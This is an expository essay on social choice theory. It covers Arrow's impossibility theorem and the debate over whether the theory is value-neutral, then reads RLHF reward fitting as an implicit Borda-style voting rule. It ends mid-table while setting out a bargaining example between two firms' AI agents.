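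| Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how the agents rank those two | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y |
| Non-Dictatorship | There is no agent whose strict preferences the group always follows | No i is such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x and y and every list of rankings |

Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and a finite number of agents, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

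Each rule in the heating vote therefore breaks at least one of them. Suppose the two agents that rank B first switch to C>B>A. Every agent still ranks A and C in the same order as before, but under plurality A's lead of 4 to 3 over C becomes a deficit of 4 to 5. Under the Borda count, A and C were tied on 8 points, and C now leads by 10 to 8. Both rules break independence, as does instant runoff on other ballots. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but can fail to produce a ranking. If three agents vote A>B>C, three vote B>C>A and three vote C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 to 3.

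### Why the conditions clash

The usual proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group of agents is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one option above another, the collective ranking does too, however the other agents rank them. By Weak Pareto, all nine agents together are decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group of two or more agents contains a smaller decisive group.

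Suppose a bloc of agents once gets x ranked above y when everyone else ranks y above x. Now let the bloc vote x>y>z, while everyone else puts y first and ranks x and z in any order. By independence, x still ranks above y, because every agent ranks those two as before. By Weak Pareto, y ranks above z, because everyone agrees on that. Social Ordering rules out cycles, so x ranks above z. This holds however everyone else ranks x and z, so by independence the bloc can always get x ranked above z. The same reasoning extends to every other pair, so a bloc that wins once on a single pair when everyone else opposes it is decisive.

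Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Let the first part vote x>y>z, the second y>z>x and all outsiders z>x>y. Both parts rank y above z, so the result does too. If the result also ranks x above z, then the first part is decisive, because it got this ranking against the votes of everyone else. If it does not, then z ranks at least as high as x, and since y ranks above z, y also ranks above x. Only the second part voted for y above x, so the second part is decisive.

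Either way, a smaller group is decisive. After at most eight such splits, the decisive group has shrunk from nine agents to one, and that agent is a dictator. Unrestricted Domain guarantees that the rule gives a result for the ballots chosen for this argument, and independence extends that result to all other ballots.

### The proof, the definition and the judgement

Anyone can check the proof, or show that plurality violates independence as defined, without having an opinion on how households should vote. Whether a group ought to insist on the condition is a separate question, as it was for anonymity in the flatmates' vote. Mongin credits Arrow with carefully separating his definition from his judgement that rational groups should satisfy the condition.

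There is a good case for that judgement. Under plurality, A wins the heating vote only because B is on the ballot. If the landlord withdrew B, which came last, C would beat A by 5 to 4. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025), a thesis on voting methods, compares independence to a ban on this "spoiler effect".

There is also a case against independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* considers whether to transfer some goods from Jones to Smith. Jones opposes the transfer and Smith favours it, and under independence a rule may use no other information about their preferences. But it seems relevant whether both think Jones has the better bundle of goods. Finding out requires asking how they rank a third possibility, in which they swap bundles, and independence treats that possibility as "irrelevant".

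Unrestricted Domain differs because a group's reasons for insisting on it may be mostly factual. The three temperatures lie on a line, and a household normally likes a temperature less the further it is from its favourite. Nobody with such preferences would rank 20°C last. When all preferences have this shape, pairwise majority cannot produce a cycle, and the nine ballots above give the ranking B>C>A. The households can therefore drop Unrestricted Domain for votes on heating and keep everything else on Arrow's list. If they want a single rule for every future vote, including votes on options that don't lie on a line, they will need to forecast which ballots are likely.

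### The formalist defence

Many economists think that social choice theory is neutral because it is mathematics. Mongin calls this the formalistic account and observes that its defenders usually state it without details. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Every theorem of social choice is a conditional: if a rule has certain properties, then it has, or lacks, some other property.
2. To assert a conditional is not to assert that its first part is true, still less that it would be good if it were.
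3. People make value judgements only when they sincerely assert that something is good, fair or just, or that someone ought to do something.
4. Social choice theory consists of theorems and the definitions they require.

It follows that people who do social choice theory make no value judgements in doing it.

The first three premises are strong. A few results are existence claims rather than conditionals, but they are no more evaluative. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1947 that economists may legitimately examine the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes with approval. A monarchist and a democrat can agree on every line of Arrow's proof. Mongin's two-stage test also exempts theorems.

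Arrow's theorem is more neutral than its reputation suggests. It shows that five conditions cannot all hold together, so any four of them imply that the fifth is false. A supporter of dictatorship could present the theorem as proof that only dictatorship satisfies the other four conditions. A defender of the Borda count could present it as proof that any decent rule must take third options into account. These readings are logically equivalent. Most textbooks present the theorem as bad news for democracy, but nothing in the proof requires that emphasis.

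The fourth premise is the weak one, because articles on social choice also explain why their conditions are attractive and often recommend a rule. A formalist can reply that these explanations and recommendations are not strictly part of the theory. Mongin answers that the importance of the theorems can only be explained in evaluative terms, and that this explanation is part of the discipline.

Where the borders of the subject are drawn matters to anyone who needs advice. The households would hire a theorist to tell them which rule to adopt, not to prove that their options conflict. On the formalist's view, recommending a rule is outside the theorist's work.

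### Choosing and naming the axioms

Social choice theorists study a tiny fraction of the rules and properties they could study. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a formula for the number of possible rules that pick one or more winners from a set of ballots. For nine agents and three options, that number is 7 to the power of 10,077,696, which has more than eight million digits. Anyone could define a property such as "A wins whenever an odd number of agents rank B last". It is as precise as independence, and theorems about it would be just as valid, but theorists don't study it because nobody wants a voting rule to have that property.

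Social choice theorists are open about how they select their axioms. *Conquering the Multiverse* describes axioms as properties that a voting method "should satisfy" and as the result of philosophical discussion. The *Lecture Notes* repeatedly follow a formal definition with an explanation that begins "Intuitively". According to Mongin, Arrow described his own conditions in terms ranging from "relevant" to "compelling".

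Theorists' selection of which conditions to study doesn't alone refute the formalist. A mathematician may study a condition because other people find it attractive, or because it leads to a pretty proof, without asserting anything about its merits. But the selection affects what readers can learn. A landlord who looks up the known properties of voting rules will find hundreds of results about conditions that theorists have liked, and may find none about the condition that matters most in their building.

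The names of the axioms are a more direct problem. "Irrelevant alternatives" sounds like a description, but Jones and Smith would dispute whether the alternatives are irrelevant. A critic could call the same condition "disregard of context". "Dictator" is just as loaded. If a woman lets her neighbours rank colours for her front door and then paints it the colour she likes best, she is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but most people would say she is within her rights.

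The names of axioms can also make a rule look better than its rivals. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* lists a result by Peyton Young that only the Borda count, a rule that also appears in the training of language models, satisfies four axioms together. They are neutrality (the rule treats all options alike), reinforcement (if two separate groups both choose an option, they also choose it when they vote together), faithfulness (a lone voter gets their first choice) and cancellation (if every pair of options is evenly split, all options tie). Plurality satisfies the first three, so its supporters need only reject cancellation, an axiom few people feel strongly about. The names can nonetheless make rejecting the Borda count sound like opposing neutrality or faithfulness.

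Value-laden names also appear in pure mathematics. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (2026) is a set theory paper about what mathematicians can prove without the axiom of choice, an assumption about infinite sets. It uses "fair voting systems" to mean rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions. Such rules can exist only when there are infinitely many voters. But however those voters are divided into a million groups, one group will get its way whenever its members agree, even if everyone in the other groups disagrees. "Fair" is therefore an odd name for these rules, and the proofs would be equally valid with a neutral one.

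Renaming the conditions therefore adequately answers this part of the objection, as it did for "cooperate" and "collude". Few authors number their conditions instead of naming them, though, partly because readers would then have no reason to keep reading.

### When an impossibility matters

Politicians and philosophers care about Arrow's theorem because they would like a rule to satisfy all five of his conditions. Without some such wish, the theorem would be only a curiosity about ranked lists, however hard it was to prove. For comparison, no rule can both always elect A and always elect B. This is also an impossibility theorem, but its proof is very short and nobody wants a rule that does both.

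*Conquering the Multiverse* concludes that, in practice, choosing a voting method is often a trade-off between axioms. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) describes the same method in population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Theorists find the largest sets of compatible axioms, which show what must be given up to keep each axiom. Progress may then come from combining these results with "one's intuition about the various axioms".

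That is a reasonable division of labour, but giving up an axiom is a "cost" only to someone who wanted it. The formalist can avoid assuming that the axiom is desirable by reporting that many people want it, but that claim needs evidence, such as a survey, and not just the author's intuition.

A dispute among economists shows how much can depend on a condition people no longer question. Abram Bergson and Samuelson wanted to rank economic outcomes by a welfare function without comparing different people's satisfaction. Arrow claimed that his theorem made this impossible, but he wrongly attributed the independence condition to Bergson.

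Samuelson replied that the theorem did not apply, because welfare economics takes people's tastes as fixed, whereas Arrow's conditions compare different sets of ballots. In the 1970s other theorists proved a version of the theorem for fixed tastes, replacing independence with a condition called Single Profile Neutrality. Roughly, if each person ranks x against y the same way they rank w against z, society must also rank the two pairs the same way.

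Samuelson attacked this condition in 1977 with an example that Mongin retells. Person 1 has 100 chocolates and person 2 has none. Suppose it would be better to move one chocolate from person 1 to person 2. Person 1 opposes this and person 2 favours it. Each takes the same side on moving all 100, so the condition implies that it must also be better to give person 2 everything. Samuelson thought that one need not be much of an egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement".

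The example gives people a reason to reject one of the theorem's conditions, though it doesn't affect the proof. Once they reject that condition, the theorem no longer rules out anything they want. In Sen's terms, a person who liked the condition until they heard about the chocolates held a nonbasic judgement. Samuelson also produced a welfare function that satisfied all the other conditions and had no dictator.

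According to Mongin, the social choice theorists ignored this. They went on telling economists that a welfare function must either be dictatorial or compare people's satisfaction, and this became the received view. The theorem had always left a third possibility, which was to give up independence or its counterpart. So the theorem was correct and carried no value judgement, but for decades specialists misreported what followed from it. On Mongin's account, the third possibility was missing from the received view because they had treated a contestable condition as settled. (This is one historian's reading of one dispute, and he also faults Samuelson for explaining himself badly.)

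### Values that the framework leaves out

Readers can in principle reject any axiom on a list, but a value that the framework can't state never appears on the list for them to accept or reject. Mongin's example is the view that a state should help its citizens become more virtuous and more knowledgeable. Standard social welfare functions start from fixed preferences, so they can't express the value of a policy meant to change what people prefer. Similarly, the nine ballots don't record that the landlord promised a tenant 22°C, so no rule that takes only ballots as input can give weight to the promise.

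A model made of rankings omits reasons as well as facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the "levelling-down objection" to egalitarianism, which Derek Parfit described. Making the better-off worse off without helping anyone increases equality. An egalitarian may agree that this would be bad overall but still think the equality is good in one respect, which critics find absurd. The two sides may rank every outcome identically and disagree only about the reasons, so rankings can't represent their disagreement.

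The limits are not permanent, though, and formal work has helped to locate them. Welfarism is the view that only information about people's welfare should count in ranking outcomes. Theorists have shown that it combines two conditions. The first prevents a rule from favouring one outcome over another for features such as greater freedom if everyone is indifferent between them. The second prevents it from favouring a person because of a characteristic such as a disability if that does not show up in the measure of welfare. Someone who feels that welfarism leaves something out can now say which condition they reject, which would have been harder to work out without the mathematics.

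### Making the axioms the object of choice

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, try to widen the range of values that a formal model can express. In ordinary social choice theory, participants have preferences over outcomes, and theorists have axioms about rules. Abramowitz and Mattei let participants have axioms too. They define a decision as a situation x (such as a set of ballots), a rule f and the resulting outcome y = f(x). An axiom is then any division of all possible decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it.

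The framework covers positions that a ranking of outcomes can't express. One person may care only about who wins, and another may insist on a certain rule whoever wins. A third may want plurality for the conference's best-paper prize but accept any rule if their own paper wins. The framework also shows what each of them needs to know to check a decision. Someone whose axiom concerns only the rule must be able to inspect the rule, while someone who wants the Borda winner to win needs only the ballots and the result.

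The distinction matters in one of their examples. A group adopts the policy "if some option beats every other in pairwise votes, use the Copeland rule, and otherwise use the Borda count". (The Copeland rule scores options by their pairwise victories, so it elects any option that beats all the others.) One stakeholder insists on the Borda count. In the vote, no option beats all the others, so the Borda winner is elected, and the organisers tell the stakeholder that they used the Borda count. Is that true?

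Suppose four agents vote A>B>C, two vote B>C>A and three vote C>A>B. The pairwise votes form a cycle, and A wins with 11 Borda points to 8 for each of the others, which satisfies the stakeholder. But if five agents had voted A>B>C and four B>C>A, the group would have elected A, which beats both rivals by 5 to 4, although B has 13 Borda points to A's 10. So the group was using a third rule that sometimes agrees with the Borda count. The statement misleads a stakeholder who insists on the Borda count itself, but not one who only wanted the Borda winner to win this time.

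The policy is also self-defeating, because it selects the Copeland rule in some cases and the Borda count in others, so anyone who follows it applies neither rule consistently. Abramowitz and Mattei call this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox, in which people can use an axiom to make decisions that end up violating it.

The paper says it does not "make any judgments" about which axioms are good, and claims only that real people hold axioms of every type it lists. That is a fair description of its classification, but its vocabulary is less neutral. It defines a statement as deceptive if the statement implies a different decision from the one actually made, so organisers who honestly misunderstood their own rule would count as deceivers, even though "deception" ordinarily implies intent and blame. The framework also identifies each axiom with the set of decisions that obey it, so it cannot distinguish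 between two people who accept the same decisions for different reasons.

When people's axioms conflict, someone has to decide whose axioms prevail. Abramowitz and Mattei examine the proposal to choose the decision that satisfies the most people's axioms. They show that for some mixtures of axioms, no single rule does this in every situation. Even where one does, the proposal is itself an aggregation rule. In the heating vote, suppose that the four agents that rank A first insist on the plurality winner, the three that rank C first insist on the instant-runoff winner, and the two that rank B first insist on the pairwise winner. Choosing A then satisfies four agents' axioms, choosing C three and choosing B two. Policy A wins again because the proposal amounts here to a plurality vote on rules, and the five agents that rank A last have the same complaint as before.

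Marie Christin Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed another method, which is to put the axioms in order of priority and follow the first one that determines an outcome. Somebody still has to choose the order, and that choice is also a value judgement. This may still be progress, since people who can't agree on a temperature can sometimes agree on a procedure. But the households could go on voting about how to vote indefinitely, so to get the boiler running this winter, they will have to accept some rule that no earlier vote has chosen.

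## Does training on human feedback measure opinion or settle disagreement?

Companies that train language models also rely on a rule that nobody voted for, though engineers usually describe it as a method of estimation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a program turns their comparisons into scores, and the company trains the model to give answers that score well. The people often disagree. The scoring is a form of measurement if their disagreements are mistakes, but if they want different things, it determines whose wishes prevail.

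### From comparisons to scores

An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that people find this simpler than ranking many answers or writing an ideal answer.

A program then fits a reward model, which assigns a single number r(y) to every answer y. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

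Pr(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Finally, the company adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(k·r(y)), where a larger k means stronger optimisation.

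The reward model gives each answer a single score, shared by all annotators. When two annotators choose differently, the fitting procedure treats them as having made different errors about the same quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes this as assuming that annotators' choices are noisy observations of a common ground truth. The assumption suits the problem of rating players in a tournament, for which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published an early version of the method in 1929. A stronger player sometimes loses, but that doesn't suggest the two players had different goals.

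### Why the fitted ranking is a Borda ranking

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), an answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, added up over all its rivals. Dividing the Borda points from the heating vote by the number of voters gives scores in this form.

Bradley–Terry fitting provably ranks answers in this order on two conditions. The program must have the true share of annotators who prefer y to z for every pair, and it must be able to give each answer any score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) established the result for language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo.

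The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. The program minimises a penalty for poor predictions:

L = −Σ P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all ordered pairs

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves L unchanged. Differentiating L with respect to r(y) and setting the result to zero gives

Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over all rivals z

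The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts for y, so the two must match for every answer. Counting each answer as tying with itself adds one half to both sides. The right side then becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and always rises with t, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when its fitted score r is higher.

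If some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, the result still holds, but the Borda score becomes a weighted average in which comparisons with those answers count for more.

### A hundred annotators and three answers

Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that his business plan is bad. Answer A is blunt, B is frank but gentle, and C avoids the subject. Sixty annotators rank the answers A>B>C and forty rank them B>C>A. The first column of figures below gives the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in each pair. The second gives the share predicted by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, and the third shows what happens if the company replaces each pair's labels with the majority's choice.

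| Pair | Actual share | Share predicted by the fit | After majority labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 100% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. B comes first, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to every rival. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

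The gap between A and B is small, but training can enlarge its effect. If the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, optimisation with k = 1 raises B to 51% and A to 38%. With k = 10, the model gives B about 95% of the time.

There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last and forty people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and report the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Someone who thinks a clear majority should get its way will prefer A, and the fit gives no reason to reject that view.

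According to Halpern and colleagues, though, many prominent projects replace the raw shares with the majority's verdict on each pair and discard the rest as noise. In the example, A then beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A comes first. The ranking now follows the Copeland rule. (Because A never loses, its score would rise without limit unless the program also penalised large scores.)

If the annotators were making independent errors about one truth, this would be a sensible way to clean the data. When each label has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a hundred labels is right about 97% of the time. But if sixty annotators want one thing from advice and forty want another, their disagreement isn't noise. The cleaning step then changes the voting rule, which changes the answer users receive.

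### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition because it depends on which other alternatives are in the sample. This matters more for language models than for elections because a model can produce any number of paraphrases of the same answer.

Suppose the sample contains three more paraphrases of A, and annotators split evenly between any two versions. A's Borda score rises to 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.7 and B's to 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6, so A overtakes B though no annotator has changed their mind. Adding three paraphrases of B instead also makes A win, by 3.0 to 2.9, because A beats each copy of B by 60 to 40, while B only ties with its own copies.

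Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is not robust to such near-duplicates and proposed a repair. Their method gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Adding a near-copy splits roughly the original's weight between the two versions, and the other answers keep most of theirs. In one example, an answer on the corner of a square has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near-copy gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42.

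They proved that under this method, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the scores as little as one likes. The proof assumes that the program has the true shares for every pair, and that each annotator values similar answers similarly. They also ran a simulation in which a language model wrote replies to "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance scored highest on the original data, but art scored highest once near-copies were added. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores both times. The simulation used one prompt and no human participants, so it shows only that the problem can occur, and the paper draws no conclusion about how often it does.

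The repair also needs a measure of distance between answers. Programs usually compute this from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two replies about a medicine could have almost identical embeddings but recommend doses that differ by a factor of ten. Annotators would then not value them similarly, and the guarantee would not apply. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with the task of specifying when answers count as close. For descriptions of Paris, that specification is partly a matter of taste. A lover of painting may consider answers about the Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay quite different, while someone looking for restaurant tips would consider them the same.

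### What a comparison leaves out

The hundred rankings also don't record how strongly anyone feels. Suppose each person values their favourite answer at 1, and the forty who prefer B value A at 0, so A averages 0.60. If the sixty who prefer A value B at 0.9, B averages 0.94 and is better. If they value B at 0.1, B averages 0.46 and A is better, even though the rankings are the same.

People choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, so the randomness in their choices provides a little information about how strongly they feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analysed how much this helps. They assume that each user assigns every answer x a value u(x) between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more consistent choices. At β = 5, a user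 who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

They measure a training method by its distortion, which is the highest average value that any model could achieve divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

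even with unlimited data. At β = 5, this is about 2.5. For the standard method, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, they proved that distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 6.4. They also proved that as β grows, the standard method's worst case is at least about β, which is twice the best possible.

An example based on their argument shows where the loss comes from. In it, 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority almost always choose A, and the majority choose the alternative 62% of the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The data don't distinguish A from the other answers, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

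It may not be a loss when the model gives one of the other answers, since four users in five would rather have any of them than A. Gölz and colleagues call average value a minimal requirement, but using it as the benchmark assumes that one person's 1 is worth the same as another's, and that a large benefit to a few can outweigh a small one to many. The word "distortion" suggests an error, but in the theorem it means distance from one particular welfare function.

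The gap grows once the company penalises drift from the starting model, and the standard method's distortion can then rise exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, annotators mostly see comparisons with a third answer, which the starting model almost never gives. The scores of the other two depend almost entirely on how each fares against the third, so the method can rank them in the wrong order. The example needs a large mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two match.

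They found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. It treats training as a game in which two models compete to give the answer that more people prefer. An equilibrium strategy in this game becomes the trained model. In the hundred-annotator example, that model always gives A, because A beats each rival by 60 to 40.

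When majorities form a cycle, Nash learning's equilibrium is a mixture of answers. In the previous section, four agents voted A>B>C, two voted B>C>A and three voted C>A>B, and the Borda count chose A. Nash learning would give A a third of the time, B a ninth and C five ninths. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that always giving the Borda winner in such cases does not represent the lack of consensus. A user who asks once still gets a single answer, and may not care how often other users get a different one.

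Collecting more data from each annotator would recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is. The time people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

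A company that had this information would still need to choose a welfare function. In one of the survey's examples, one answer is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The two answers tie if the values are averaged, but the first wins if they are multiplied.

### When everyone agrees

The Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. Real reward models can, because they cannot give each answer an arbitrary score. They compute scores from an answer's features so that they can also score answers no annotator has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward that is a weighted sum of features cannot implement the Borda count exactly. As a consequence, Halpern and colleagues write, standard training with such a reward can reverse a unanimous preference.

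Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give an example with three votes in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The voters are written principles, as in training methods where a company lists principles and asks which answer follows each one better. Helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one. In almost all the comparisons, the more helpful answer is less harmless, and the loss in harmlessness is larger than the gain in helpfulness. The majority favours the more helpful answer each time, so the best-fitting score rises as the sum of the two qualities falls. In another pair, one answer is slightly better on both counts and gets all three votes, but the fitted score ranks it lower because its sum is higher.

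The failure can still occur with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree. They also proved it for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of larger networks. The proofs use sets of answers constructed to produce the failure, so they don't show how often a commercial reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

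Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy recovered unanimity for rewards that are weighted sums, in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly, the differences are all the same size, and at least two voters have different priorities. If the sizes vary, unanimity can fail again.

Even the idealised data did not guarantee majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority's ranking whenever there is a consistent one. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable here. If 51% of the votes favour one direction and 49% another, the rule would have to follow the first completely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. They write that in many applications one may prefer something in between. They state this value judgement openly, and it is easy to separate from the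 proofs.

### Estimation or decision?

When a single annotator supplies all the labels and chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, fitting the model is a sound way to estimate that annotator's scores. Procaccia and colleagues note that the fitted scores converge on the annotator's own as comparisons accumulate. The same is true of a group who apply one standard with the same kind of random error, such as proofreaders judging which of several summaries of a contract contains the fewest mistakes.

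In that situation it hardly matters which voting rule the fit resembles. An answer with a higher true score wins more than half of its comparisons with any lower-scoring answer, and it also does better against every third answer, so the Borda count and pairwise majority voting give the same ranking. When annotators want different things, the two rankings can differ, and the choice between them determines whose preferences are satisfied. The fit is then a collective decision that annotators and users usually don't know about.

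A company that has enough labels on every pair of answers to a prompt can test whether a single set of scores could have produced them, assuming the chance of error depends only on the gap in quality. In the hundred-annotator example, no single set could have, because the Borda count puts B first and the majority puts A first. The misfit also appears in the table, where the fitted scores predict that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, but 60% do. Few companies will have enough labels for this test, since a model often writes new answers for each comparison and each pair gets a single label.

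Passing the test would not prove that annotators share a standard. If half the annotators rank the answers A>B>C and half rank them C>B>A, every pair splits 50–50. Equal scores for all three answers fit these labels perfectly, as they would if every annotator were indifferent and chose at random.

The company could tell these populations apart by showing annotators the same pair again a month later. Indifferent annotators would repeat their earlier choice about half the time, while those with firm views would nearly always repeat it. Retesting costs little compared with the rest of training, and it would give much better evidence than the pooled labels about whether disagreement is noise.

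But a stable disagreement can still come from error. Forty annotators might consistently prefer an answer that says antibiotics cure flu, and a company that overrides them is correcting a mistake. The forty who dislike blunt advice are not mistaken about anything, yet their labels would look the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires medical evidence, which the labels do not contain. Many prompts also involve both kinds of disagreement, because one answer about vaccines may be more accurate than another and also more condescending.

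A single training run can therefore be estimation on some prompts and a decision on others. The case for calling it estimation is strongest where answers can be checked independently, as in arithmetic or computer code. For advice, politics and manners, the burden of proof should be on anyone who claims that the minority's labels are noise.

### Does naming the rule make it neutral?

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) write that modern alignment pipelines "are not value-neutral optimization procedures". This is right if it means that the pipelines favour some annotators' wishes over others'. But it doesn't follow that anybody made a value judgement in Mongin's sense. An engineer may use the Bradley–Terry fit only because everyone else does, in which case the formula takes the place of a value judgement, as with the flatmates' electricity contract.

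The theorem helps because outsiders can learn from it which formula is in use. The fit ranks answers by the average share of people who prefer them to a rival. This claim is descriptive, and a modeller can compare it with the results of majority labelling and Nash learning, then leave the choice to the company or its regulator. Defenders of neutrality want this division of labour, and here it works fairly well.

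However, the description is exact only under the theorem's conditions. A company that announced "we use the Borda count" would be describing an ideal version of its system, since its actual reward model might reverse a preference that everyone shares. The company also can't avoid choosing a rule, because any way of fitting scores to conflicting labels amounts to one, even discarding the minority's labels. An and Du's open problems include who should choose the axioms and weights, and how others could contest the choice.

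In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training largely sidesteps how to combine people's preferences. They propose stating the aims first. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. A planner can then ask for the model that maximises total welfare subject to explicit limits, such as a bound on the harm to any individual or group.

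The second set of values for the hundred annotators shows what such a limit would do. The sixty value A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the forty value A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving A produces the highest average, 0.60, but leaves the forty with nothing. If the planner requires an average of at least 0.4 for each group, the best model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is worth 0.64 to the sixty and 0.40 to the forty. The overall average per person falls by about 0.06, to about 0.54, and anyone can see this loss and object to it.

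The method needs an estimate of each person's utility, which pooled comparisons don't supply. It also assumes that the goal is to maximise total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi: a social preference that satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent whenever everyone is, must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. As with Arrow's theorem, the conclusion depends on the axioms, and someone who would rather give everybody a utility of 2 than give half of them 3 and the rest 1 has a reason to question them. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights or the planner's limit. A limit of 0.1 would let the model give A 90% of the time, and at 0.6 no mixture of answers would satisfy both groups.

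## Can game theory choose a fair bargain between AI agents?

A company that trains a language model can set one limit, or one set of weights, for everyone who uses it, but when two companies' agents bargain, neither company can set the terms for both. Each agent pursues its owner's payoff, and a modeller might hope that finding the equilibria will be enough to identify the right bargain.

### Two warehouses

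Suppose two delivery firms, Ash and Birch, would both benefit from sharing a warehouse, and two sites are available. North is worth 8 to Ash and 2 to Birch, and South is worth 3 to Ash and 4 to Birch. Each firm's agent names a site. If they name different sites, the talks fail and neither firm gains anything. The table lists Ash's payoff first.

| | Birch's agent names North | Birch's agent names South |
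|---|---|---|
| Ash's agent names North | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ash's agent names South | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

If both agents name North, either would lose by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if both name South, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. In a third equilibrium the agents choose at random, with Ash's agent naming North two times in three and Birch's three times in eleven. The talks then fail 58% of the time, and Ash averages only 2.2 and Birch 1.3. If the agents can follow a weighted coin that both see, every weighting gives another equilibrium.

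So equilibrium analysis leaves every efficient outcome from (8, 2) to (3, 4) open. This is a bargaining problem, in which several outcomes would benefit both parties but they disagree over which is best. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines it in the usual formal way, as a set of possible payoffs and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Here that point is (0, 0).

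### Four solutions and their axioms

A bargaining solution is a rule that selects an outcome from any bargaining problem. Four are common, and they do not all select the same warehouse. One selects the outcome with the largest total payoff, which is North, with 10 to South's 7. Another selects the outcome whose smaller payoff is largest, which is South, with 3 to North's 2.

The agents can also choose by lottery. If they choose North with probability p and South otherwise, Ash expects 3 + 5p and Birch expects 4 − 2p. John Nash's solution maximises the product of these, 12 + 14p − 10p², which is largest when p = 0.7. Ash then expects 6.5 and Birch 2.6. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Ash could gain at most 8 and Birch at most 4, so under their rule Ash expects twice as much as Birch, which happens when p = 5/9.

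| Solution | What it selects | Chance of North | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum | 100% | 8, 2 |
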